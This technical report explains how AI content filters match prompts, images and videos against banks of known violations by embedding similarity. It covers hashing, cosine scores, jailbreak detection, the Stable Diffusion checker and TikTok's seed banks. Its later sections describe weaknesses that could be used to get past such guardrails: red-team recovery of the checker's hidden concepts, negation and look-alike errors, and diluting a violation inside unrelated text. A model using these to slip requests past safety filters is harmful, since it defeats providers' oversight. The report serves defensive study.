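# Enforcing AI content policies by embedding similarity to known violations

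## How similarity matching enforces a policy

Companies that run chatbots, image generators and video platforms publish content policies, which set out what users may ask for and what the service may produce or show. One way to enforce these policies automatically is to compare each new prompt or output with items that people have already judged to break them. The company stores those earlier violations as lists of numbers, converts each new item into the same kind of list, and acts when the new list is close enough to a stored one.

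For language models, a filter like this is a type of guardrail. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), defines a guardrail as a tool that checks either the user's prompt before it reaches the model or the model's answer before it reaches the user, and returns "allow" or "block". If the guardrail returns "block", the user gets a stock refusal instead of the answer. Similarity matching is one way to make that decision. Other guardrails use a trained classifier, which is a model fitted on labelled examples to output a violation score, or an LLM judge, which is a large language model given the policy and asked whether the item breaks it.

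### From identical copies to similar meanings

Platforms were matching content against known violations before chatbots existed. To keep known illegal images off their services, they began with hashes, which are short fingerprints that an algorithm computes from a file. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, explains that changing a single pixel gives an image a completely different cryptographic hash. Two files with the same hash are therefore, for practical purposes, identical. A platform with a list of such hashes can catch exact copies with almost no false alarms, but it misses an image that someone has cropped or saved in another format.

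Perceptual hashes deal with that problem by giving similar pictures similar fingerprints. In a simple example from Ofcom, the software shrinks the picture, turns it grey, and divides it into a five-by-five grid. It then writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one, and the resulting row of 25 digits is the hash. Saving the picture at slightly lower quality hardly changes which squares are bright, so few or no digits change. The platform counts two pictures as a match if their hashes differ by less than a set amount.

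Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA, a related but more refined scheme, in 2009 to find child sexual abuse material. Microsoft says PhotoDNA converts an image to greyscale, divides it into a grid and assigns a number to each square. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel write in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* that hundreds of technology companies use it.

Apple's NeuralHash replaces the hand-designed grid with a neural network. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), a colour photograph keeps the same hash when it is converted to black and white, or slightly cropped or resized. Apple planned to run the check on users' devices before photos went to its cloud storage, but withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash nevertheless remains on all Apple devices, and that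 both it and PhotoDNA produce false matches and misses. NeuralHash already uses part of the method this report covers, because its network first computes an embedding, which is a numerical description of the image. A second step then reduces the embedding to a short hash.

A perceptual hash, though, compares pictures, not the things in them. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may. This is the right behaviour for an operator looking for copies of a known file. A policy about language needs something else, because two versions of the same forbidden request may have hardly a word in common.

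In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) describe how defences for language models have followed a similar path, from string matching and fixed patterns to rules of thumb and then to machine learning. Microsoft's commercial filtering service offers methods from both an early and a late stage of this path. According to its *Custom categories* documentation, a customer can respond to a new wave of unwanted content with a blocklist, which matches only exact text, or with a "rapid" custom category, which matches meaning using embedding search and a lightweight classifier.

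### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers, also called a vector, that an embedding model computes from a text, image or video so that similar items get nearby vectors. In OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, the smaller of the two current models produces 1,536 numbers by default and the larger produces 3,072. A person usually can't interpret a single number on its own. The useful information is in the whole vector's position relative to other vectors.

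The meaning of "similar" here depends on how the developers trained the embedding model. One model may learn to put passages with similar wording and content close together. Another, as Galinkin and Sablotny point out, may learn to put questions close to their answers, which suits a search engine. Neither goal is based on a content policy, so a provider who uses such a model for enforcement relies on a general measure of similarity that may not suit the task.

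The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors **a** and **b**,

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the first numbers of the two vectors together, then the second numbers, and so on, and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Vectors that point the same way score 1, perpendicular vectors score 0 and opposite vectors score −1.

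The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, which means they point in nearly the same direction. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) doesn't change the similarity, because it depends only on the angle between the vectors.

Many embedding models simplify the calculation further by scaling their vectors to length 1. OpenAI does this for all its embeddings, so the denominator is always 1 and the dot product alone gives the cosine. For such vectors, the squared straight-line distance equals 2 − 2 cos(**a**, **b**), so ranking entries by distance or by cosine gives the same order. When vectors vary in length, the two rankings can differ. Galinkin and Sablotny tried both measures on their task and dropped straight-line distance because it did very poorly compared with cosine similarity.

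### One prompt through the system

Suppose a provider forbids help with phishing, which means tricking people into handing over passwords through deceptive messages. Its moderators have collected three past violations. Entry A asks for an email in a bank's name that gets customers to type in their password, entry B asks for a fake parcel-delivery text message, and entry C asks for a copy of a company's payroll login page. The provider runs all three through an embedding model and stores the vectors in a violation bank, or bank, where each item is called an entry (some systems call it a seed). To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, suppose each vector has only two numbers, with A at (3, 4), B at (0, 1) and C at (4, −3).

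A user now asks for a security notice that impersonates a lender to get the reader's login details. The prompt shares few words with entry A, so a blocklist of exact phrases would let it through. The system passes the prompt to the same embedding model, which returns, say, (4, 3). It then computes the cosine similarity between this vector and every entry in the bank. The most similar entry is the prompt's nearest neighbour, which here is entry A, with a similarity of 0.96.

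The threshold is the similarity above which the system acts. If E(x) is the embedding of item x, the system finds the largest value of cos(E(x), **v**) over all entries **v** in the bank and compares it with the threshold. Our provider has set two thresholds. It blocks anything above 0.90, sends anything between 0.80 and 0.90 to review, and lets the rest pass. The phishing request scores 0.96, so the system blocks it and the user receives a refusal before the language model generates any text.

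Two other prompts arrive in the same minute, one from a bank employee who wants a leaflet warning customers about emails that ask for passwords, and one from someone who wants a lentil soup recipe.

| New prompt | Its vector | Entry A | Entry B | Entry C | Best score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice posing as a lender | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.96 | Block |
| Leaflet warning about scam emails | (12, 5) | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.86 | Review |
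| Lentil soup | (−4, 3) | 0.00 | 0.60 | −1.00 | 0.60 | Pass |

The vectors and cut-offs are invented, and workable values differ between embedding models. The score is the cosine of an angle, so a best score of 0.60 for the soup recipe does not mean a 60 per cent chance that it breaks the policy. Finding out how often content with that score breaks the policy requires testing.

Comparing a prompt against every vector in a large bank is slow, so OpenAI recommends a vector database, which is software built to find the nearest vectors quickly. Some systems use the k nearest neighbours, meaning the k most similar entries, instead of only the closest one. In the design that Galinkin and Sablotny tested, the bank holds both benign prompts and known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to abandon its safety training. The system gives each jailbreak among the neighbours a positive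 score and each benign prompt a negative one, then takes the average. When k is 1, the label of the closest entry determines the result. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (Wong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that requires less computation because it measures the prompt's similarity to a single stored point, the centre of a set of known unsafe prompts.

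A high score doesn't have to lead to a block, either. Wong and colleagues use it to choose the instructions that the language model receives with the prompt, which range from mild guidance to strict refusal. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a video moderation system in which similarity to a bank of high-risk videos only selects candidates. A slower model that needs more computation then checks those candidates in a second stage. In our example, it would be up to such a second stage, or a human reviewer, to clear the leaflet.

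### Two ways to be wrong

The leaflet is a look-alike, a benign item that resembles a violation in topic or wording. If its score had been 0.91, the provider would have refused a bank employee who was trying to prevent fraud. The false positive rate is the share of benign items that the system flags. The system can also miss a violation whose highest score falls below the threshold, perhaps because its wording is unusual or because the bank of known violations contains nothing like it. The miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is the share of violating items that go unflagged. Raising the threshold flags fewer look-alikes but misses more violations, and lowering it does the reverse.

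Galinkin and Sablotny measured both errors for a plain nearest-neighbour lookup. They gathered 17,085 prompts, of which 1,580 were known jailbreaks, and set a fifth aside for testing. With the best-performing embedding model and k set to 1, the lookup flagged 3.1 per cent of benign prompts and missed 12.0 per cent of jailbreaks. With ten neighbours, both figures were slightly worse, at 4.1 and 12.6 per cent. These results are respectable for such a simple method, but the test prompts came from the same collections as the stored ones, which presumably inflates the accuracy of a method based on resemblance. Whether a provider can accept the rate of false flags also depends on how much benign traffic it has.

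### The same steps on outputs

The same procedure can check images as well as prompts. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, comes with a safety checker that applies it to finished pictures, as *DiffGuard* (2024) describes. Before the user gets the image, a model called CLIP computes its embedding. The checker takes the cosine similarity between that embedding and 17 stored vectors, each of which represents a sensitive concept and has its own threshold. If any similarity exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black picture. The developers deliberately concealed the list of concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer, according to a note for the model's documentation, Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*. The checker differs from our phishing example in that its vectors represent concepts rather than particular past images, but it makes the same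 comparison.

The production system in *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (2025) embeds newly published videos, compares them with seed videos, and flags a match for review, restricts it or escalates it to further moderation. It also monitors the quality of its matches and adjusts the seeds and thresholds.

### What the method takes for granted

All these systems rely on the assumption that the closer a text is to known violations in the vector space, the more likely it is to breach the policy. Galinkin and Sablotny write that a vector database is a natural fit if jailbreak attempts have some semantic structure that embeddings can capture. Their results give the assumption some support. The lookup caught 88 per cent of the jailbreaks in the test, even though the words and short phrases in jailbreaks and ordinary prompts have quite similar distributions.

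Jailbreaks may be an easy case, however, because people share them on internet forums, so a new one is often adapted from an old one and closely resembles it. Similarity is less useful for enforcing a policy on phishing. A scam email and a leaflet warning against it share a topic and much of their vocabulary, and may even contain the same sentences. They differ in how the writer intends them to be used, and an embedding model trained to capture general similarity won't necessarily place them far apart.

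The bank lists past cases but does not state the rule they broke. The blog Educated Guesswork made this point about Apple's plan. Apple described its system as a scan for child abuse material, but the database entries are "just images" to the matching process, and Apple could have searched for everyone with a copy of a certain digital artwork by adding it to the database. Similarly, the vectors in the phishing bank do not record why the moderators objected to entry A. They cover a new case only to the extent that it resembles an old one, so the choice of entries largely determines what the filter prohibits, as careful drafting does in a written rule. If the provider rewrites its policy to allow mock phishing emails for staff training, the filter will go on refusing them until someone changes the bank, the threshold or the step that follows a match.

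## Building the bank of known violations

The entries in a bank serve as a written rule would, so its builders have to decide early what an entry should consist of.

### Whole prompts, chunks and centres

An entry can be a whole prompt, stored as the moderators found it, like the three entries in the phishing bank. When the filter blocks a message, staff can easily check the match by comparing the message with the entry. Long prompts work less well as entries because the embedding model produces a single vector for the entire text. If a request for a phishing email takes up two lines of a three-page prompt about office administration, the vector mostly represents office administration. That entry may match innocent memos and miss the same phishing request made on its own.

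Splitting text into chunks and embedding each one keeps those two lines from getting lost. Gilhuly, writing for the software company Arize, describes a guard that does this to every incoming prompt. By default it compares each chunk with ten stored jailbreaks and blocks the prompt if any chunk has a cosine similarity above 0.8 to any of them. In Arize's own test, the guard stopped 86.4 per cent of 656 jailbreaks, which is good for ten examples, but it also flagged 14.0 per cent of 2,000 ordinary prompts.

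Some of those false alarms may come from the chunking itself, since every chunk can match by accident. If each chunk had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others, a prompt of 20 chunks would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one accidental match (1 − 0.99²⁰). The real figure would be lower because chunks of one prompt share a subject, but long prompts are still at greater risk than short ones. Splitting the stored violations into chunks is riskier still, because most pieces of a violation are harmless on their own. For example, the polite opening of a phishing email would become an entry, and letters from real banks would match it.

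A provider can instead keep only the centre of a set of entries, as in the variant from Wong and colleagues. This works well only if the prompts form one tight group, as the phishing bank shows. Scaling its three vectors to length 1 and averaging them gives a centre in the direction (7, 6).

| Item to check | Best score against the three entries | Score against their centre |
|---|---|---|
| Notice posing as a lender | 0.96 | 1.00 |
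| Leaflet warning about scam emails | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Exact copy of entry B (parcel text message) | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Exact copy of entry C (payroll login page) | 1.00 | 0.22 |

With the same thresholds as before, the filter would now block the leaflet and let through exact copies of two known violations. The centre lies between the three entries, where a look-alike happens to be. Staff also can't read the centre as they would a prompt. Keeping the real items closest to the centre solves that second problem. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* to select past moderation decisions to show a model as examples.

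### Concept descriptions: the Stable Diffusion checker

An entry can be a written description of a forbidden concept instead of a past violation. The safety checker in Stable Diffusion compares finished pictures with such descriptions. It uses CLIP, an embedding model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions so that a picture and a fitting caption get nearby vectors. The developers could therefore embed a short phrase such as "explicit content" and compare pictures with it, without collecting any forbidden images.

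The developers published only the vectors of their 17 concepts, but *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) recovered the phrases behind 15 of them exactly and found close matches for the other two. All 17 referred to nudity or sex. Their thresholds ranged from 0.18 to 0.22. Those values would block almost everything in the phishing example, so a threshold means little apart from its embedding model. Three further concepts described children. If a picture came close to one of these, the checker lowered the 17 thresholds by 0.01.

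Violence and gore were missing from the list. Even violent pictures of children passed, because the three child concepts only made the checks for sexual content stricter. The developers knew about other dangerous uses, since CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* lists gore, disinformation and impersonation as misuse alongside sexual content. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) found that the checker covered one of 11 categories of unsafe image taken from an OpenAI content policy.

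The checker did fairly well within that one category. Qu and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.833 on real photographs. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged images that are truly unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe images that get flagged, and has a maximum of 1. The score fell to 0.727 on AI-generated images, which the checker is meant to screen. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* that the checker agreed with human labels on only 59.0 per cent of 400 generated images, against 89.2 per cent for a moderation API. Much of that gap probably reflects the checker's short list of concepts, because their definition of unsafe included violent, disturbing, hateful and political images.

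A short phrase also matches whatever the embedding model associates with it. Rando and colleagues asked for photographs of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of 15 harmless results. It blocked none when they replaced him with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". The vectors for pictures of Trump were close to the one for "nsfw" (not safe for work). In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski (2023) rejected the checker as a research tool because of its high false positive rate, but accepted that it could be used to warn users.

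Hiding the list made these faults harder to find. The developers told Rando and colleagues that they hid the phrases to spare users explicit language, but this also kept companies building on the model from seeing that the filter ignored violence.

### How TikTok chooses its entries

On video platforms, a dangerous stunt can spread through thousands of imitations within days, before anyone has enough labelled examples to train a classifier. TikTok built a similarity system for such trends, and *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* describes its five parts: seed selection, an embedding model, a retrieval service that computes the similarities, an auto-action service that chooses a response using preset thresholds, and a feedback loop that tracks how many of the top matches are correct.

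TikTok's engineers regard seed selection as the most critical part, and one of their three methods is clustering. Copies of a trend form a dense cluster in the vector space, so an algorithm can search for clusters and propose videos near their centres as seeds. The engineers tried K-means, which needs the number of clusters in advance, and DBSCAN, which doesn't and can find clusters of any shape. DBSCAN worked better. Clustering can show what is spreading but not whether it breaks a rule, because harmless dance crazes form clusters too.

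Another way is to look at a seed's precision over some past period, which is the fraction of the videos it matched that were violations. A seed that matched 200 videos last week, 180 of them violations, has a precision of 0.9. TikTok keeps seeds whose precision exceeds a set level, assuming that the next period will resemble the last. A new seed has no record, however, and precision doesn't measure how many violations a seed misses, so a seed that matches only exact copies of itself can have a precision of 1 while adding very little to the filter.

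Moderators supply the remaining seeds by hand. They watch user reports, notice new trends and upload what TikTok calls "golden seeds".

Human judgement matters here because both past decisions and close matches contain many errors. Majumdar and colleagues relabelled 1,000 posts that the social network Bluesky had moderated, and judged only 83.7 per cent of them to violate its policy. A bank filled straight from those records would have had about one bad entry in six. The share among all moderated posts may differ, because the researchers balanced the sample across nine labels. They also examined the 1,000 unmoderated posts most similar to the moderated ones, and found that 34.6 per cent broke the rules, compared with 2.7 per cent of posts drawn at random. Similarity is therefore a good way to find candidates for the bank, but if Bluesky had added them all automatically, about two-thirds of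 the new entries would have been benign, and each would have matched more benign posts.

### Supervised contrastive training

TikTok trained its own embedding model rather than relying on a general one, because two videos can look alike but carry different risks. It used 430 million videos, 230 million of which had detailed labels such as a "risk title" naming the type of violation. Training took 20 days on 32 graphics processors. One version of the model uses only the pictures, and a multimodal version also uses the accompanying text.

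The method, supervised contrastive learning, pulls together the vectors of videos that share a label and pushes the others apart. The engineers feed the model a batch in which every video appears in two slightly altered versions. For each version *i*, the training procedure computes a penalty:

Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ · zₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ) ]

Here zᵢ is the vector for *i*, and P(i) is the set of other items in the batch with the same label. The first sum runs over every *p* in that set, and the sum in the denominator runs over every item *a* in the batch except *i*. The constant τ, called the temperature, sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the penalty. The total penalty is the sum over all *i*, and training adjusts the model to reduce it.

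For example, a batch might contain a video, one partner with the same label, and two unrelated videos, with τ set to 0.1. If the video's dot product is 0.9 with its partner and 0.2 and 0.1 with the unrelated videos, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.999 and the penalty is close to zero. If an unrelated video instead scores 0.9 because it looks similar, and the partner scores only 0.2, the fraction drops to about 0.0009 and the penalty rises to 7. Training then changes the model so that shared risk counts for more than shared appearance.

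To see how much this helped, the engineers trained four models on the same data and measured the precision of their top 200 matches in four moderation tasks. TikTok's model scored between 0.69 and 0.89. A model trained with CLIP's method, which uses no risk labels, scored between 0.09 and 0.56. Unfamiliar material can't explain its poor result, because it was trained on TikTok's own videos.

The labels may contribute more to the performance of TikTok's model than contrastive training does. ResNet50, an image model the engineers trained as an ordinary classifier on labelled data, came within four percentage points of TikTok's model on every task. But labels don't explain all of the performance, because MoCo, another method that doesn't use them, reached 0.65 to 0.82.

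### The test on 25 trends

For their main test, the engineers gathered 25 trends of between 200 and 20,000 videos each and mixed in random benign videos, up to 50 for every violating one. They randomly chose 5 per cent of each trend's videos as seeds and scored each video by its highest cosine similarity to any seed. They compared this method with a multimodal classifier they had trained under similar conditions.

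| System | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Similarity search, pictures only | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Similarity search, multimodal | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen benign video, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. PR-AUC summarises precision across all levels of recall. It falls quickly when many benign videos score near the top, which is why the classifier looks passable on ROC-AUC and poor on PR-AUC.

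The comparison favors the similarity system, however, because the seeds came from the trends being tested, while the classifier's training data contained none of those trends. For a trend of 20,000 videos, the similarity system had 1,000 examples of what it was meant to find. The result therefore reflects the value of fresh examples as much as the value of similarity search. A fairer test would compare the system with a small classifier trained on the same seeds. The test is still useful in practice, because a platform facing a new trend does have only a few examples and a classifier that predates them.

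Similarity search also did better in live use. TikTok checked three current trends by hand, 486 videos in all. Similarity search found between 95.8 and 100 per cent of the videos in each trend, and the classifier found between 0.9 and 2.1 per cent. The paper doesn't explain how staff counted the total, and any video that everyone missed would make both figures too high. Across the platform, adding the system raised the number of moderation actions by 10.3 per cent without significantly changing other key measures.

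The system's main attraction was speed: it could handle a new trend within one day, while updating a classifier took an average of five. It also cut the cost of handling trends by more than 80 per cent, and product staff could add the seeds themselves without waiting for engineers. The engineers call the approach "train-free". Each new trend requires no further training, but the embedding model itself was trained on 230 million labelled videos.

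*Filter-And-Refine* describes a two-stage system, also from TikTok, in which the seed bank removes 97.5 per cent of traffic before the slower model runs. The engineers acknowledge that the system can miss violations, because a video that resembles no seed never reaches the slower model.

### Duplicates

In TikTok's tests, adding seeds helped until they made up about 10 per cent of a trend, after which the gains were marginal. By then most new seeds presumably resembled ones already in the bank. If the filter uses only the nearest neighbour, a duplicate takes up storage and search time without catching anything new.

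Duplicates can do harm in other designs. Suppose a filter averages the labels of the ten nearest neighbours, and the bank holds ten copies of one popular jailbreak. If a benign prompt somewhat resembles that jailbreak, all ten of its nearest neighbours may be copies of it, even if several different benign entries are almost as close. Duplicates also pull a cluster's centre towards the most copied text. A simple remedy is to reject a new entry when its similarity to an existing one with the same label exceeds a very high threshold, such as 0.98. The provider can still count how often each entry recurs to see which attacks are common.

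### Removing bad entries

The best-documented failure to retire an entry comes from Facebook. In September 2020 a user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating a person on the ground. According to *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews moderation at Facebook's owner, Meta, a reviewer mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank of forbidden images. Facebook removed the post in January 2022. The mistake got through even though Meta's rules required two reviewers to agree on every addition to that bank.

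Meta had also removed other people's posts of the same cartoon. Those people and the original user filed 215 appeals, of which 210 succeeded, but each success restored only one post and the image stayed in the bank. The appeals triggered an automatic alert to Meta's engineers, yet Meta still hadn't removed the image from the bank a month later, when the Oversight Board raised the case.

Meta's bank used hashes, so the error affected only copies of one picture. The same mistake in an embedding bank could have affected other cartoons about police violence. An attacker might plant such an entry.

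Meta's reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes several safeguards. One is an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends a group of matched items after a few successful appeals so that staff can review them again. For some established banks, teams remove items with many appeals within 48 hours. The Board had asked Meta to publish error rates for each policy, but Meta declined, saying that they would give an incomplete picture of its enforcement. Chatbot providers may find appeals less useful, because a user who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or leave. They would need to check samples of blocked prompts, as TikTok does when it tracks the precision of its top matches.

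Meta also keeps "ignore" banks of benign images to stop the system from removing them again. Doing the same with embeddings is risky. A hash exempts only one picture and its close copies, but if the filter classifies each request by its nearest entry, a benign embedding exempts everything closer to it than to any known violation. Suppose the phishing provider stores the warning leaflet, with its vector (12, 5), as a benign entry. The notice posing as a lender has a similarity of 0.96 to entry A but 0.97 to the leaflet, so the filter would now let the phishing request through.

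### Exact and approximate search

Comparing a new item with every entry is called exact search. For 10,000 entries of 1,536 numbers each, it takes about 15 million multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in milliseconds. Platforms that check hundreds of millions of videos a day, or keep millions of entries, often use approximate search. Some indexes sort the vectors into groups and search only the groups nearest the query. Others link each vector to its neighbours and follow the links towards the query. Both save time by skipping most of the bank, so they can miss an entry that should have matched.

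Engineers measure this error by recall, here the share of the true *k* nearest neighbours that a search returns. They usually tune an index to reach a target average recall, but an average can hide serious failures. If *k* is 10 and average recall is 0.9, every search may have missed one neighbour, or one search in ten may have missed all ten. The second case is far worse for a content filter. *Towards Robustness* (2025) therefore proposes a measure based on each query's recall and the minimum recall that an application requires.

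Loh and Lee (2026), in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, measured how common such failures are. They tuned several indexes to an average recall of 0.99 and searched for the 100 nearest neighbours. Between 5 and 19 per cent of ordinary queries fell below that target. For queries unlike the stored data, such as text used to search for images, the share was 51 to 99.6 per cent when the indexes were tuned without a sample of such queries. The indexes also got worse as the data changed. After five rounds of adding and deleting 10 per cent of the vectors, the share of queries below target on one index rose from 13.5 to 22.3 per cent.

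The danger is smaller than these numbers suggest for a filter that needs only one match. A query with recall below 0.99 has missed at least two of its 100 nearest neighbours, but the nearest may still be among those it found. The pattern is still bad for enforcement, because an oddly worded violation already scores lower against the bank and may also be the kind of query on which an approximate index performs worst. Adding new violations every day and retiring old ones also subjects the index to the constant changes that reduce recall.

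Loh and Lee's alternative lets the operator set a minimum recall and a maximum probability that any given query falls short of it. The guarantee still holds after insertions and deletions, as long as the queries and updates don't depend on a random setting that the operator keeps secret. Single queries took about 2.5 times as long as with a conventional graph index tuned to 0.99 recall. A provider with a few thousand stored prompts can avoid the problem by searching the whole bank every time.

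## What the similarity score measures and misses

Searching the whole bank guarantees that the filter finds the nearest entry, but that entry may be irrelevant to the policy, because the embedding model's training determines what counts as near.

### What training counts as close

A provider without labels on the scale of TikTok's 230 million videos will probably use a general embedding model. Developers train such models with much the same contrastive penalty, but on pairs of related texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it. The other texts in each batch are mostly about other subjects, so the model can usually find the right match by topic and vocabulary alone. Learning to separate a request for a scam from a warning about the same scam does little to reduce the penalty, because the two seldom appear in the same batch as possible matches for the same text.

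Tests of embedding models also reward matching by topic. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) describes a standard test in which people rate how similar two sentences are. A pair gets 0 if the sentences are on different topics, 0.2 if they share a topic but aren't equivalent, and 1 if they are completely equivalent. Cao objects that this scale mainly reflects topic and leaves out negation.

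Permission is even harder to detect, because it often isn't in the text. A criminal and a security firm hired to test a bank's staff can send identical prompts, which get identical vectors.

### One request and its look-alikes

Entry B in the phishing bank, the fake parcel message, shows how an embedding that records only which words appear can give a text and its negation a high similarity score. Suppose the entry reads "Write a fake parcel delivery text message" and the embedding has one number for each word in the dictionary, set to 1 if the text contains that word and 0 if it doesn't. The cosine similarity of two texts is then the number of words they share, divided by the square root of the product of their word counts. The entry has seven words. Its negation adds "Do not", making nine, so the similarity is 7/√(7 × 9) = 0.88.

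| New text | Words shared with the entry | Similarity | Breaks the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not write a fake parcel delivery text message | 7 | 0.88 | No |
| Police warn of a fake parcel delivery text message | 6 | 0.76 | No |
| How do I spot a fake parcel delivery text message? | 6 | 0.72 | No |
| Draft an SMS posing as a courier to collect card numbers | 1 | 0.11 | Yes |

Only the last text breaks the policy, and it has the lowest score. Any threshold low enough to catch it would also flag the negation, the news report and the question about prevention. A trained embedding model gives the last text a much higher score because it has learned that an SMS is a text message and that couriers deliver parcels. It does less to lower the other three scores, since those texts are about fake parcel messages.

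### Negation

Cao measured how much of this problem remains in trained models. In one test, Cao compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase that people had rated 0.96 for similarity. Eight of nine embedding models scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both 0.95.

That sentence was an unusually bad case. Across all pairs that people had rated 0.8 or more, the models placed the negation closer than the paraphrase about 23 per cent of the time, and for pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, they did so about half the time. Cao produced the negations with a tool that adds or removes words such as "not", so they kept nearly all the original wording, unlike the paraphrases.

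An older experiment comes closer to what a filter does. *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested four embedding models on requests like those people send to customer-service bots and voice assistants. The models were given a request such as "I want to order a pizza", its negation, and another text with the same intent. When the other text was a plain request ("I need pizza"), it was closer to the original than the negation was in only 19 to 24 per cent of cases. When it was a hint ("I am really hungry"), the figure was 2 to 4 per cent.

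If a bank of known violations contained the original request, any threshold that caught the plain request would also flag the negation in at least 76 per cent of cases. Human reviewers judged that 9 of 59 negations still conveyed the original intent, but these errors in the test are too few to explain the result.

Negation is rare in users' requests about scams but common in chatbots' replies, because chatbots often decline to write them. A refusal that repeats the request ("I can't help you write a fake parcel delivery message") is close to a negation of the violation, so an output filter could block the chatbot's own refusals.

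The vectors do contain information about negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), a study of models that embed both images and text, compares the vector for a concept with the vector for "not" plus that concept. Adding "not" moved the vector in a fairly consistent direction, by 31 per cent of its length. If both vectors have length 1, a distance of 0.31 between them gives a cosine similarity of 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95. Negation hardly affects the score because cosine similarity combines this change with everything else in the vector.

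Cao recovered some of this information by giving more weight to the dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negations. On a harder test, where the model had to find the paraphrase among three candidates, 200 training examples raised average accuracy from 59 to 74 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes a more compute-intensive method, retraining the embedding model on contrasting sentences written by a large language model. A provider could try either method with violations and their look-alikes, though a method that works for the word "not" might not work for intent, which is more varied.

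Some newer embedding models accept an instruction along with the text. *LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives* (2026) used one such model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, with an instruction to identify the "manipulative intent" of posts, to avoid grouping them by topic. Such instructions don't always work. In the pizza experiment, two of the four models received an instruction to represent the purpose of the text, but they did no better than the other two at telling requests from negations.

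Leaving out the instruction can also make rankings worse. *Robustness Risk of Conversational Retrieval* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models without an instruction often ranked conversational noise among the top results, even when the collection contained little of it.

### Look-alikes

Look-alikes are common. In the Bluesky study by Majumdar and colleagues, about two-thirds of the closest matches were benign. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) adds indirect evidence from a detector that uses a language model's internal signals instead of embeddings. The detector performed worse when the benign test prompts touched on sensitive subjects, such as drugs in a story, than when they were routine requests.

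A provider that tests its filter only on recipes and holiday plans will probably underestimate how often the filter blocks journalists, novelists and fraud investigators. Storing a similar but harmless example beside each violation can help, though it carries the risk seen with the stored leaflet.

### Dilution in long texts

Even a word-for-word copy of a violation can get a low score if it sits inside a longer text. An embedding model typically computes a vector for each token, which is a word or part of a word, and then combines them into one vector in a step called pooling. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat the result as an average of the text's sentence vectors. Suppose a text has k sentences, each with a vector of length 1, and let D be the average of 1 − cos over all pairs of sentences. The average similarity between the text and its own sentences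 is then

√(1 − (k − 1)D/k)

If all k sentences have the same vector, D is 0 and the similarity is 1. If their vectors are all perpendicular to each other, D is 1 and the similarity is 1/√k, which is 0.32 for ten sentences.

A hidden violation can score lower than this average. Suppose one sentence matches an entry exactly, and the rest of the prompt consists of sentences about office administration whose vectors are perpendicular to the entry's. If the office sentences' vectors are also perpendicular to one another, the prompt's similarity to the entry is 1/√(1 + m), where m is the number of office sentences. If they all point the same way, their sum is longer and the similarity is only 1/√(1 + m²).

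| Office sentences around the violation | Similarity if each has its own subject | Similarity if all share one subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 0.32 | 0.11 |

With the phishing provider's thresholds, adding a single unrelated sentence to an exact copy of an entry would lower its score below the 0.80 needed for review. The score falls less with real embedding models, because they process the sentences together and rarely give unrelated ones perpendicular vectors.

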